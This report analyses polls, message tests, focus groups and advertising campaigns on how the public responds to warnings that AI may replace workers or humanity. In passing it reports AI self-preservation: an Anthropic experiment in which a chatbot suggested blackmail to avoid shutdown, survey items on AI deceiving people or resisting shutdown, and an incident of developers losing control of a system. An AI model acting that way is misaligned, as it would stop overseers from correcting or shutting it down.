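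Kotcher and colleagues also asked about attitudes before and after the ranking, which the AI survey did not. Afterward, participants were more worried about fossil fuels and more supportive of clean energy. But because everyone had read all ten statements, nobody can tell which ones caused the change.

### Do reminders of death put people off?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* uses terror management theory, a psychological theory about how people cope with knowing they will die, to explain why extinction ranked last. According to the theory, a reminder of death makes people anxious, and they protect themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and avoiding or rejecting the information. A message that everyone will die would trigger this defense, so most people would dismiss it after it caught their attention.

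The paper gives two further reasons. People underestimate exponential growth, so they find scenarios of rapidly improving AI unrealistic. They also engage more easily with things they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. By its own account, the paper has no direct experimental evidence that reminders of death or a lack of personal reference points have these effects on people's views of AI.

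Hoes and Gilardi's headlines and the Oxford study's frightening article increased readers' belief in the risk of extinction. If people rejected extinction messages as the theory suggests, reading one should have left their beliefs unchanged or pushed them toward denial. In the AI Impacts polls, estimates of the risk fell overall only when counterarguments accompanied the warning, and those counterarguments explain the drop more simply than fear of death does.

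The theory fits the results on action better, since extinction came far behind job loss in Social Change Lab's trial. People could accept that AI might kill everyone and then avoid thinking about it, but the same pattern could also appear if they felt helpless or believed the danger was decades away.

The ranking doesn't fit the theory well, because weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet messages about them beat messages about inequality and mental health. The paper suggests that international tension had raised their score. That may be true, but it would mean that the effect of reminding people of death is fairly easy to overcome. The paper's other main example of successful communication also involves death. Google searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero for years and rose in August 2025, during coverage of a 16-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot.

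The lack of a personal reference point fits these cases better. People know what a nuclear explosion looks like, and a parent can imagine losing a child. The paper makes this argument when it explains why *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion. Many viewers at the time remembered cities in ruins.

The two explanations have different implications for a replacement message. If talk of death puts people off, a message about people living comfortably while AI runs the world should do better than one about extinction. If the problem is that people can't picture the event, this message has the same weakness, and only messages about replacement at work or in relationships would avoid it.

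Seismic's own polling offers some support for those everyday versions. In June 2025, it surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Concern about AI's effect on relationships (60%) was about as common as concern about its effect on jobs (57%). The paper therefore recommends "Children & Relationships" as a theme, although the theme in its message test covered only children.

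### Six reasons not to build superhuman AI

Extinction did much better in a survey that let people rate each risk on its own. The polling firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) first described "superhuman AI" as far exceeding the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks, and said that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. People then rated six risks as good or bad reasons not to develop the technology.

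The table gives the share of people who called each risk a good reason. It also divides them by their score on a 16-question quiz about what AI can already do. About 24% scored high, 61% scored in the middle and 15% scored low.

| Risk | All | High score | Middle score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential extinction of humanity | 66% | 79% | 65% | 48% |
| AI systems becoming impossible to control | 66% | 77% | 66% | 52% |
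| Replacing human decision-making | 65% | 75% | 65% | 49% |
| Concentration of power in AI's creators | 65% | 75% | 65% | 48% |
| Systems improving beyond human intervention | 64% | 75% | 63% | 52% |
| Transformation of human society and values | 61% | 66% | 61% | 50% |

The first four reasons are practically tied, since a one-point gap is within the margin of error for a sample of 2,000. This is mildly encouraging for campaigners who want to use a replacement message. The idea that AI would replace human decision-making is close to what Williams calls handover, and about as many people accept it as a reason to hold back as accept the possibility that everyone dies. Concern about humanity losing its say is therefore not limited to philosophers.

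This doesn't mean the four messages would be equally persuasive, because people can call every risk a good reason without finding them equally important. If everyone scored lost jobs 9 out of 10, harm to children 8 and extinction 7, all three would get near-unanimous approval in a survey like this one. In a MaxDiff survey, extinction would lose every comparison with the other two. The results of both surveys can therefore be accurate, especially since the list for superhuman AI included neither jobs nor children alongside extinction.

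Mass unemployment was on a separate list of risks from "expert-level AI", which would perform about as well as skilled humans. Of the respondents, 61% called it a good reason not to build the technology, slightly fewer than the 63% who said so about a massive concentration of wealth and power. The 66% for extinction came from a question about a different technology, so comparing it with the 61% doesn't show that extinction worries people more than unemployment does.

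People may also have answered the six questions out of a general feeling about AI instead of judging each risk. Someone who dislikes the whole project will agree that each risk is a good reason to stop it. The answers rise and fall together. The figure for extinction is 31 points higher among people with high quiz scores than among those with low scores, and the figure for replacing decisions is 26 points higher. Within each group, the figures for different risks are mostly a few points apart.

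Bryson Gillette interprets the pattern to mean that people who know more about AI recognize its risks more readily. That may be partly true, but the quiz biases the result. Some of its questions were about whether AI can already deceive humans or act to prevent its own shutdown, and the correct answer was "yes". People who think the worst of AI would get those right even if they knew nothing about it. Inattentive people would score badly on the quiz and give more scattered ratings, which would widen the gap further.

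People may also consider something a good reason not to build superhuman AI without finding it decisive. In the same survey, 67% said that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and 66% said extinction was a good reason not to, so at least 33% must have agreed with both. The ratings don't show which message would persuade these people to give the risk more weight.

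### How many people already believe the accusation

None of the six risks involves anyone's intentions, since even "replacing human decision-making" could happen by accident. A CBS News (2026) poll of 2,064 American adults, conducted by YouGov in May, came closer to asking about motive. It asked whether AI companies and developers are trying to encourage the use of AI for each of four purposes.

Of the respondents, 78% said the companies want to replace human workers, and the same share said they want to give themselves more power. The figures were not much lower for more flattering purposes, at 71% for scientific and medical advances and 68% for making people's tasks easier. At least 46% must therefore believe that the companies want both to replace workers and to make tasks easier. They may see no contradiction, since a company can sell one product that helps accountants and another that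 replaces them.

About four in five people already believe the employment version of the replacement message, including most Republicans (71%) and most Democrats (83%). The poll didn't ask whether anyone wants AI to replace humanity as a species.

Respondents had much less confidence in a remedy. Only 32% thought US government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately, and 67% thought it would not. Democrats were the most likely to believe that the companies want to replace workers and also the most pessimistic about policy, with 80% expecting it to fall short, though the poll was taken during a Republican administration. These people already suspect the companies, so a believable plan is probably what many of them still lack.

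### Two polls, with and without "replace"

In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between two visions for governing AI. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026) gives the exact wording. The first vision began "AI should serve people, not replace them" and called for human control, honest claims, limits on concentrated power, protection of children and relationships, privacy rights, and accountability for companies. The second favored fast progress, light rules and letting markets decide. Respondents preferred the first by 80% to 10%.

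Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports that voters reject the "race to replace" approach to AI, but respondents weren't given that approach to accept or reject. The losing statement was about speed and regulation and didn't mention replacing anyone. People who chose the other statement may have done so out of concern for their privacy or their children. Because that statement combined several reasons, the poll can't show how much of the support, if any, came from its opening sentence.

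The rest of the poll gives some idea of what the bundle added. Just before seeing it, the same people chose between five pairs of statements on narrower subjects. The institute's preferred statement got 77% on human control, 73% on relationships, 73% on personal freedom and data, 72% on accountability and 69% on monopolies. The bundle scored about 7 points above their average and 3 points above the highest. Making five similar choices first may have raised support for the bundle.

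Only one of the five statements, the one on relationships, was about replacement. It said that AI should not replace family, friends, faith and community, and it did 4 points worse than the statement on human control. But it faced a more attractive opposing statement, which defended an AI tutor or companion for users who want one. The gap was wider when people rated each principle on its own. About 72% agreed that AI should not supplant the relationships that give life meaning, while 85% agreed that humans should be able to understand, limit and override AI. So the poll gives no evidence that a message about replacement appeals to more people than one about control.

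The AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that conducts polls on AI policy, asked 1,007 likely voters a similar question in June without mentioning replacement. One option was no regulation, with users legally responsible for illegal activity. The other was mandatory safety and security measures for the most advanced systems, including guardrails against bioweapons and against AI evading human control. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the institute's report, found that 78% chose the mandatory measures and 8% chose no regulation.

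Both margins are 70 points. It is tempting to conclude that talk of replacement adds nothing, but two separate polls can't establish that. The February poll has a margin of error of 4.7 points and the June poll 4.2, so the margin for the difference between them is

√(4.7² + 4.2²) ≈ 6.3 points

The 2-point difference between 80% and 78% is therefore compatible with anything from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 8. That range assumes the polls were otherwise identical, but they took place four months apart, described different policies, offered different alternatives and asked different questions beforehand. Any of these differences could have hidden a real effect of the word "replace" or created a false one.

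The institute could have tested the effect of the first sentence by showing a random half of its sample the same vision without it. But to detect a 2-point difference reliably, it would have needed about 6,500 people in each half. With its sample of 1,004, it could have reliably detected only a difference of about 7 points or more.

Both sponsors also have a stake in the subject. The Future of Life Institute wants strict limits on AI, and the AI Policy Institute promotes its results to policymakers. Sponsors choose the answer options, so they rarely need to falsify anything to get a favorable result. However, surveys by organizations that don't campaign on AI also find majorities for more regulation. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that 68% of American adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Most Americans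 do want more regulation, but the size of that majority varies from about two-thirds to four-fifths depending on the question.

### How much room is left

These polls show how easily a ceiling effect could hide the replacement message's effect in a test. In June, 86% of voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, 6% disagreed and the rest weren't sure. Even a message that won over every undecided voter would add only 9 points. On mandatory standards versus no regulation, 14% were undecided, so a message that won over half of them would add 7 points. The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* found even less room for support to grow in competitive Senate and House races, where 81% wanted guardrails.

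However, some of the ceiling comes from how the questions are worded. One item asked whether people agreed that there is "a serious risk" of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure this risk is addressed, and 84% did. Anyone who agrees that the risk is serious can hardly deny that Congress should ensure it is addressed.

Support was lower when people heard both sides. In the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), 71% supported mandatory pre-release safety tests after reading that opponents feared slower innovation and too much government control. Support was 65% for a formal review process and 59% for government testing for national security risks. The institute's report describes its central questions as including the counterargument, but the question that produced the 78% result gave no argument for leaving AI unregulated, which the industry would supply in a real campaign.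 Support may have more room to rise or fall than the highest figures suggest.

These opinions may also be less settled than they look. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026) quotes the pollster Daron Shaw saying that attitudes toward AI's efficacy and regulation "remain fluid". In the same poll, 79% of voters felt that they control technology and 20% felt that it controls them, nearly the same as 30 years ago. Voters who feel in control may support an off switch in a survey without thinking it urgent.

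In March 2026, Blue Rose Research found that AI was climbing faster than any other issue in importance but still ranked 30th out of 40, which leaves it plenty of room to rise. The February and June polls asked only which policy people preferred, so they can't show whether talk of replacement makes people care more about AI.

How strongly people agree can also depend on the statement. In February, 67% strongly agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, but only 45% strongly agreed with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be safe. Another 24% weren't sure about the prohibition, so it has more people left to persuade.

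### What else is on the menu

The June poll offered the same two bans twice, each time against a different alternative. Changing the alternative had a much larger effect than any difference in wording between the two polls.

| Ban | Alternative | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful AI, until research proves it safe | No regulation | 63% | 73% | 56% | 60% |
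| More powerful AI, until research proves it safe | Guardrails | 21% | 26% | 18% | 19% |
| New data centers in your community | Data centers without AI-specific rules | 57% | 63% | 49% | 59% |
| New data centers in your community | Data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 44% | 29% | 41% |

Support for a ban on more powerful AI fell 42 points, from 63% to 21%, when the alternative was guardrails instead of no regulation. The toplines list no smaller sample for either question, so the same people apparently answered both. If so, at least two in five voters prefer a ban to no regulation but wouldn't choose it over guardrails. Supporters and opponents of a ban could each truthfully cite one of these results in their favor.

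Support for banning local data centers fell from 57% to 38%, although the wording of the ban was identical. The drop was about the same among Democrats, Republicans and independents. The guardrails applied to the AI systems and did nothing about a data center's noise, water use or effect on electricity bills. This suggests that some people who oppose a data center are really objecting to unregulated AI.

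But the guardrails were also a bundle, which could include safety requirements, transparency rules, protection against extreme risks, and job protections such as retraining. The promise of retraining may have won people over, or any option with safeguards may look reasonable beside one without. Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025) found in *Views of AI and data centers* that the most appealing approach to building more data centers was one that protected consumers from high costs and environmental damage. Those safeguards are different, so people may simply prefer proposals that come with conditions.

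The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) says in its opening paragraph that a data center gets "majority support" once it has guardrails. But a data center with guardrails got only 47% when the alternative was a ban. It got 73% when the alternative was a data center without rules, but respondents to that question could not choose to have no data center. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 61% opposed local data centers in the summer of 2026, up 12 points in four months, while the share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI did not change.

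A test of the replacement message could make use of this sensitivity. When voters were asked to choose between a ban on more powerful AI and guardrails, 66% chose guardrails and 13% weren't sure, so support for the ban has a lot of room to grow. The message also gives people a reason to switch to the ban. Guardrails make sense to someone who thinks AI companies are pursuing a worthwhile goal carelessly, but they make less sense if that person comes to believe the goal is to replace people.

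## Focus groups and written reactions

Voters will switch from supporting guardrails to supporting a ban only if they believe the accusation. Polls with fixed answer choices seldom show why people believe or dismiss a claim, but focus groups and written comments give some of the reasons. Their samples are small or unrepresentative, so they are better for finding objections than for estimating how common each one is.

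### Warnings from technology executives

Engagious held its dial sessions on July 28 and 29 and August 13 and 20, 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The idea was to start with problems people already worry about, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then call for regulation.

In the first round, the script's warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives, and Engagious doesn't explain why. Conservatives may have distrusted the executives, suspected them of boasting about their products, or disliked one of the three. The script cited all three together, so a campaigner can't tell whether a different choice of executives would have worked better.

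The choice probably matters, because many listeners will have an opinion of Musk before they hear what he says about AI. *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026) found that 44% of British people who intend to vote for Reform UK, a right-wing populist party, have a favorable opinion of him, compared with 3% of Green voters.

A successionist message would use executives' words differently. A warning relies on listeners trusting the speaker, who knows the technology and says it is dangerous, while an admission of intent is quoted to make them distrust the speaker because of what he has revealed he wants. Someone who dismisses Altman's warnings as salesmanship might readily believe an admission from him, since people don't usually make up discreditable things about themselves. Engagious tested only warnings, so neither its result nor the liberals' response is evidence for or against quoting successionists.

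Admissions also have weak points. Listeners have to accept that the quotation is fair, that the speaker meant it, and that he has the power to act on it. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (80000_Hours, 2026), Sun recalls a conversation at a conference with someone whose real worry was that "the monkeys [humans] are still running the show" after advanced AI arrives. The quotation would make a startling advertisement, but the speaker is anonymous, and any company replying to it would quote Sun's comment that she doesn't think the belief is common within the AI labs.

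By contrast, Musk is well known and anyone can check the wording of his "biological bootloader" post, but people disagree about what he meant. A useful experiment would show some people a warning from a well-known executive and others an admission from the same executive, with the rest of the message unchanged.

### An incident in place of a quotation

In the second round, the Hugging Face incident replaced the executives' warnings. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and it horrified many of them. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect."

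The August script's acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like science fiction may have helped too, by raising the objection before participants could. Participants later mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, and Engagious thinks the acknowledgment may have given them a familiar reference point. A third group that heard about the incident without the acknowledgment would have helped to separate the effects of the two.

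Even if the incident accounted for the whole effect, it would be the wrong kind of evidence for a replacement message, because it shows what an AI system can do when its developers lose control of it, not what the developers want. A replacement message would need an example of something a company did on purpose, such as dismissing a department after announcing that AI would do its work. Campaigners can find such examples, but their evidence that technologists want AI to take humanity's place is mostly remarks.

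Engagious made another change that comes closer to the idea of replacement. In July, it argued in its script that AI is making people dumber, which did poorly because participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. In August, it called AI "dehumanizing" instead, which scored much better, slightly more so with liberals than with conservatives. This blames the technology rather than insulting listeners with a claim they can check against their own experience and reject. But "dehumanizing" is vague, and participants could have been thinking of automated customer service, chatbot companions or a job interview conducted by software, none of which requires anyone to have planned humanity's replacement.

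Participants backed the proposed policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. There were six:

- safety tests by the Department of Energy
- mandatory reports of worrying incidents
- a "kill switch" for use in a crisis
- tighter export controls on AI chips
- freedom for states to pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing
- more say for citizens over data centers

This makes it hard to know what the more frightening August script achieved. If people already supported the policies in July while doubting the danger, convincing them of the danger couldn't add much support, though it may have made the policies seem more urgent. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly in both rounds and preferred specific measures to "more regulation." A replacement message aimed at them should probably end with one of those measures.

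Engagious also tested an opposing script, which promised great advances in health, food production and the economy. Participants didn't believe many of the claims. That is mildly good news for campaigners, but the script only promised benefits, and one that denied the accusation may work better.

The two-page summary of these sessions omits the number of participants, the dial scores, the full scripts and the funder's name. Without these details, "much better" could mean a large gap among 80 people or a small one among 20. Engagious also has some incentive to find that the second draft succeeded, because its website offers to test and refine messages so that clients can proceed "knowing that your message will work."

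### A message that says "replace"

The closest thing to a published test of a replacement message comes from Britain. Stone's report is the final version of *UK Compass*, whose dial test was mentioned earlier. The Minderoo Foundation paid for it and, according to Stone, had no role in the design or conclusions. Between November 27 and December 19, 2025, about 2,900 adults heard recordings of five messages in random order. They rated each message moment by moment on a slider, then gave it a rating out of 100 after it ended.

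The message about workers praised the working people who built the country, then said that "global corporations want to replace UK workers with AI." It accused the corporations of sending the profits abroad and called this "selling out." It proposed giving workers and unions a seat at the table. The message therefore has an accused party, an intention and a victim, but it concerns jobs, not the human species.

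| Message | Accused party | Accusation | Rating afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | US tech firms led by billionaires | Taking creative work without permission or payment | 75.4 |
| Independent regulator | Large companies | Wanting to add risky AI to vital systems without oversight | 72.7 |
| Workers | Global corporations | Wanting to replace UK workers | 72.2 |
| Long-term risk | Nobody | None | 70.4 |
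| Innovation and growth | Nobody | None | 67.1 |

Stone concludes that the best predictor of success is whether a message identifies an actor, a concrete harm and a clear remedy. The order of the messages in the table fits this conclusion, but five messages are too few to establish it, especially as they also differ in subject, policy and quality of writing. The message on long-term risk warned that AI could surpass human intelligence and escape control. It blamed no one, yet it came within two points of the message that accused corporations of replacing workers. Accusing companies of recklessness did about as well as accusing them of wanting to replace people.

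The claim that hopeful messages collapse on reflection also looks overstated. The innovation message scored 68.7 at the end of the recording and 67.1 in the later rating. Its score fell several points in two of the six groups into which Stone sorts the public, but rose in the most enthusiastic group.

The workers message scored highest in two groups where 94% to 96% of people already want stronger laws. It scored 79.4 among "Alarmed Populists", who are deeply worried about AI and distrust the government, and 76.6 among "Pragmatic Sceptics", who use AI heavily and want it governed. Among "Market Optimists", the only group in which most people are excited about AI, it scored 65.4, slightly below the long-term warning. The report's chart shows it scoring below 70 in three of the six groups, although Stone writes that it scored above 70 in all of them.

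These ratings also measure persuasiveness, not policy support. As in the AI Impacts polls, people may call a message convincing without changing their views.

### The moment of the accusation

Listeners' slider ratings rose 12 points during the patriotic opening, then dropped when the speaker accused corporations of wanting to replace workers. Two groups fell below the neutral mark of 50: the "Uncertain Middle", who have few firm views on AI (47.5), and the "Disengaged Traditionalists", who rarely use it (48.9). Ratings recovered as the speaker turned to the remedy, and ended at 68.8 on average.

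Stone's explanation is that people were expressing dislike of what the corporations want, not of the message. This is plausible, because ratings also dipped when the regulator message described dangerous AI in vital systems. Ratings of the copyright message jumped 11.6 points in eight seconds around the line "that's not progress, it's robbery," so listeners have no general objection to harsh words about companies. But a person who found the accusation far-fetched would also have moved the slider down. To tell the two reactions apart, researchers could ask people afterward whether they had doubted the speaker or disliked the corporations' plan.

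The follow-up focus groups left out some of the people whose answers would have been most useful. In April 2026, Stone moderated five online sessions with 48 people in total. Four sessions matched groups from the survey, and the fifth was for women in closely contested Labour seats who were thinking of leaving the party. No session was for the Disengaged Traditionalists, who make up 24% of the public and were one of the two groups that fell below neutral.

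Those who did take part mostly accepted the accusation but objected to the patriotic language around it. In one session, most people gave the workers message four out of five, and a single mother named Yasmin asked why the money was going abroad. In two later sessions with professionals, five of nine participants rejected the opening about factories and docks. Farah, who works for a council in Birmingham, said it was written "about us" and not "for us." In another session, three people gave the message the lowest possible score, and one warned that Reform UK would use the same appeal more effectively.

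Flora, an employment lawyer, suggested opening instead with workers in call centers, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms. American campaigners might consider her advice, since the Future of Life Institute's advertisement takes a similar tone when it praises the hands that built America. Americans may respond differently to patriotism, but it could still put off listeners who would otherwise accept the advertisement's argument.

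### Money or control

Another comparison in Stone's survey comes close to isolating the alleged motive. People chose between a statement in favor of supporting innovators and one of two versions of a statement that Britain needs to rein in billionaires and wealthy corporations. One version said they use AI to expand their fortunes at the expense of jobs and wages. The other said they use it "to take over and control too many aspects of our lives."

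| Group | Chose regulation: fortunes | Chose regulation: takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed Populists | 91% | 85% |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | 77% | 81% |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | 68% | 66% |
| Uncertain Middle | 55% | 55% |
| Hopeful Regulators | 44% | 41% |
| Market Optimists | 31% | 42% |

Weighting the six groups equally gives averages of 61% and 62%. Changing the motive from greed to control made almost no difference overall, although it may have won over some Market Optimists and lost some Alarmed Populists. Stone says the takeover version did slightly better among the most populist groups, but in the figures it did worse among the Alarmed Populists.

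This suggests that a more sinister motive doesn't necessarily make a message stronger. However, in this statement, wealthy people use AI to take over. The survey didn't ask about the much stranger goal of successionists, who want AI to replace humanity.

Who the message accuses may matter more than why it accuses them. In a randomized part of the survey, people rated how important it was for the government to create strong laws on AI. Adding "rather than relying on technology from the United States" raised the share who thought it important by 10 points nationally, while adding "before China does" raised it by 2. The wording about the United States also changes the question, because someone might want British technology more than strict laws. Still, a British campaign that accuses "US tech companies" of wanting to replace people would probably benefit from existing suspicion.

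### Respect and personal responsibility

People who talk about losing work to AI often mean more than losing pay. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that respect and replaceability came up frequently in Seismic's focus groups, and argues that the worry is tied to people's sense of their own value. The participants' own words are better evidence for this than the paper's point that people were anxious even though American unemployment was only 4.2%. That point proves little, because people can expect to lose their jobs next year while unemployment is low today.

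Other groups have expressed the same feeling more plainly. In Independent Center's *Independent Voters Are Telling Us the Truth About AI* (2026), a man named Thomas hoped AI wouldn't take every job because he didn't want to be "sitting at home with nothing to do." Independent Center classes this as a worry about economic security, but Thomas didn't mention money. He was describing the threat to human standing discussed earlier, in terms anyone can picture. Campaigners could reasonably borrow his words to convey what people would lose if machines took over.

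Worry about being replaceable doesn't necessarily become a political demand. People in Seismic's focus groups cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own work with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Jobs ranked first in Seismic's MaxDiff ranking, but even the most compelling message can lead people to retrain rather than act politically.

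A replacement message might help here. Adapting is a sensible response to losing a job to AI if nobody intended the loss, but it looks more like giving in if identifiable people set out to take the job. In that case, it makes sense to ask the government to stop them. This is perhaps the best argument for adding intent to a job-loss message. None of these studies tested this argument, and workers who have been told for years to keep their skills current may still blame themselves.

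Some people have already given up on a political solution. Stone classified 13 of the 48 British participants as believing that government action on AI was possible and worth demanding, and 9 as believing it wouldn't come. The other 26 expressed both attitudes during a session. Liberals in the August dial tests had similar doubts. Some worried that companies would flout the rules or that the government would enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" A message that makes an accusation without offering a believable remedy could push the 26 people with mixed views toward resignation.

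People don't often bring up the intentions of AI's makers unprompted. When Americans described their views in their own words for Slingshot Strategies' *FOCUS POLL*, their most common worries were lack of regulation, job loss and misinformation, while a few mentioned the attitude of those who build AI. Campaigners would therefore have to explain a successionist message to most of its audience from scratch.

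### Objections to the extinction statement

In 2023, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked 1,101 Americans whether they agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, and why. Its report *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the written answers of the 342 who disagreed by objection, and an answer could contain more than one. The last two columns of the table are predictions about how each version of a replacement message would fare, since nobody has tested these versions.

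| Objection in 2023 | Share of those who disagreed | Message about replacing workers | Successionist message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | Answers it for people worried about work | Leaves it standing |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23.4% | Avoids it | Probably worsens it |
| Not a threat yet | 21.6% | Answers it where AI is already taking jobs | Answers it in part |
| Humans will control AI | 8.8% | Answers it | Answers it |
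| AI has benefits | 8.8% | May worsen it | May worsen it |
| AI isn't capable of harm | 5% | Answers it in part | Answers it in part |
| It's science fiction | 2.9% | Avoids it | Worsens it |

Many people objected that AI was nowhere near as bad as pandemics or nuclear war. This was the most common objection, and it was partly a reaction to the statement's wording, which ranked AI alongside both. A "they want to replace you" message that doesn't make the comparison wouldn't provoke that reply. Others said climate change was more urgent, and they might say the same about technologists' plans for the far future.

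About half of those who disagreed said that other things mattered more, that AI wasn't a threat yet, or both. People can hold either view and still think AI could become dangerous. A successionist message partly answers the "not yet" objection, because the intention to replace people exists today even if the technology doesn't. But a listener can reply that the intention is harmless until someone can act on it.

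The accusation works best against the belief that AI will only do what people program it to do. That belief eases fears of a machine that rebels, but it is much less reassuring if the programmers want AI to replace people. The same goes for the argument that AI has no emotions and so no reason to take over, because its makers could give it one. These objections were fairly uncommon, which limits the accusation's value to campaigners, but they haven't disappeared. In April 2026, a British participant in Stone's groups said of an AI that escaped control, "you can just turn it off," and another compared the warnings to the panic about the year 2000.

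The main weakness of a successionist message is that people may not believe it. Someone who thinks extinction is far-fetched would have to accept both that the danger is real and that some people welcome it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* points out that films have led audiences to associate an AI takeover with superhero villains, and a technologist who looks forward to the end of human rule sounds just like one. The August dial test suggests that a message might overcome this disbelief by admitting that the claim sounds like a film and then presenting something that really happened.

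These objections show what people thought in 2023, when one person wrote that Siri couldn't reliably take down a text message. AI has improved enormously since then. The sample came from Prolific, and Rethink Priorities didn't weight it to match the population. People may also have given reasons that came to mind afterward instead of the ones that moved them, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges, so answering an objection wouldn't necessarily change anyone's view.

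Some conservative men in the 2026 dial tests raised a newer objection. They worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself. A message that accuses only American technologists doesn't address this worry and might strengthen it, since the men could conclude that another country's machines would replace them instead. Most of them supported a binding international agreement, and a campaign that wants their votes would probably have to propose one.

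## Public campaigns and the opposition to them

Outside a test, people can ignore a message, and those it accuses can respond. Campaigners have used replacement messages in television advertisements, petitions and interviews, and have warned about AI in online videos. Published figures show how much they spent and how many people watched, but not whether anyone changed their mind about regulation.

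### "Protect What's Human"

The Future of Life Institute launched its Protect What's Human advertisements on February 9, 2026, in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. Hardin puts the budget at up to $8 million, starting with a six- or seven-figure sum for each state. The institute is spending $1.2 million on television, streaming and online advertising in North Carolina, according to the local news site Cardinal & Pine.

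The 60-second advertisement "Hands" praises the hands that built America and closes with the words "Protect what's human, regulate AI." In the Future of Life Institute's "Wisdom", also 60 seconds long, the narrator asks whether the next generation will still have the friendships, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents. The narrator adds that machines can't raise children and that "we should have a say" in AI's future.

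Aguirre told Cardinal & Pine that companies are aiming AI at replacing people as workers, companions, therapists and lovers, and that this "has not happened by accident". He also said the companies are telling investors that AI will let employers replace much of their workforce. The advertisements leave all of this out, and viewers hear only that tools never replaced the people who held them. Even if the advertisements had a large effect, it would therefore mostly be evidence about the threat to human standing, not about the accusation that companies are deliberately trying to replace people.

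Web and news searches turned up no published evaluation of the campaign, such as a randomized advertising study. None of the searches was specifically for polls in the five states before and after the advertisements, or for bills the campaign may have helped to pass. Hardin reports that several of the states were already considering AI laws and that large majorities in all five already supported regulation, so a new law alone would be weak evidence that the campaign worked.

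The institute's national polls can't show whether the advertisements changed opinion. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that, four months before the advertisements began, three-quarters of adults wanted strong regulation. Ten days after the launch, the institute ran another poll, of 1,004 voters. The five states where the advertisements were running have about 9% of the country's population, so only about 90 of those voters would have lived there.

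The campaign may also have been too small to have a measurable effect. Abramovitch and Chen estimate in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* that a dollar of YouTube advertising buys about eight minutes of viewing. At that price, $1.2 million would pay for 9.6 million showings of a one-minute advertisement, or slightly more than one for each adult in North Carolina. Television prices differ, and some people would see the advertisement many times and others never. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, participants read a whole statement about job losses, and even then the effect was no longer detectable two months later.

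Ekō's online petition, *Stop the Race to Replace Humans*, makes the accusation more openly. It names Musk and Altman, calls the public their test subjects, and argues that AI should "enrich humanity, not wipe us out". It also blames AI for surveillance, addicted children, higher energy and healthcare bills, and a richer elite, so people could be signing in response to any of these. Ekō could cheaply test the effect of the word "replace" by showing a random half of visitors a version without it and comparing how many sign.

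### Large audiences for warnings

ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026. It got far more views by paying established creators. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, one paid collaboration got 1.6 million views, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science show SciShow got 1.8 million.

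Much of that audience probably follows SciShow and would have watched whatever the subject. ControlAI would have to compare the episode with SciShow's usual figures to find out how much interest the warning added, and it would need a control group to find out whether the warning persuaded anyone. Hank Green, the YouTube star behind SciShow, has also interviewed a coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about extinction from AI. Green is not a typical viewer, but he has heard the case at length and helped to spread it, and he still says he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

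Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, told the Inquirer about a video that flopped at first. It described an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Spartz replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video then got 10 million views. The new title probably got more people to click, but with a single video it's hard to rule out luck or a change in YouTube's recommendations. Spartz didn't report whether viewers became more worried, or whether some felt cheated when they learned the murder was part of a laboratory exercise.

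Advocates have tried to measure the value of such videos more carefully. Abramovitch and Chen start with the minutes people spend watching, on the assumption that the average viewer watches about a third of a video, and then adjust for quality:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = viewer-minutes × Qₐ × Q_f × Q_m

Qₐ is higher for a more influential audience. Q_f measures how well a video gets an important message across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber. Q_m runs from −1 to 1 and measures how close the message is to what the evaluator wants people to hear. Good channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar.

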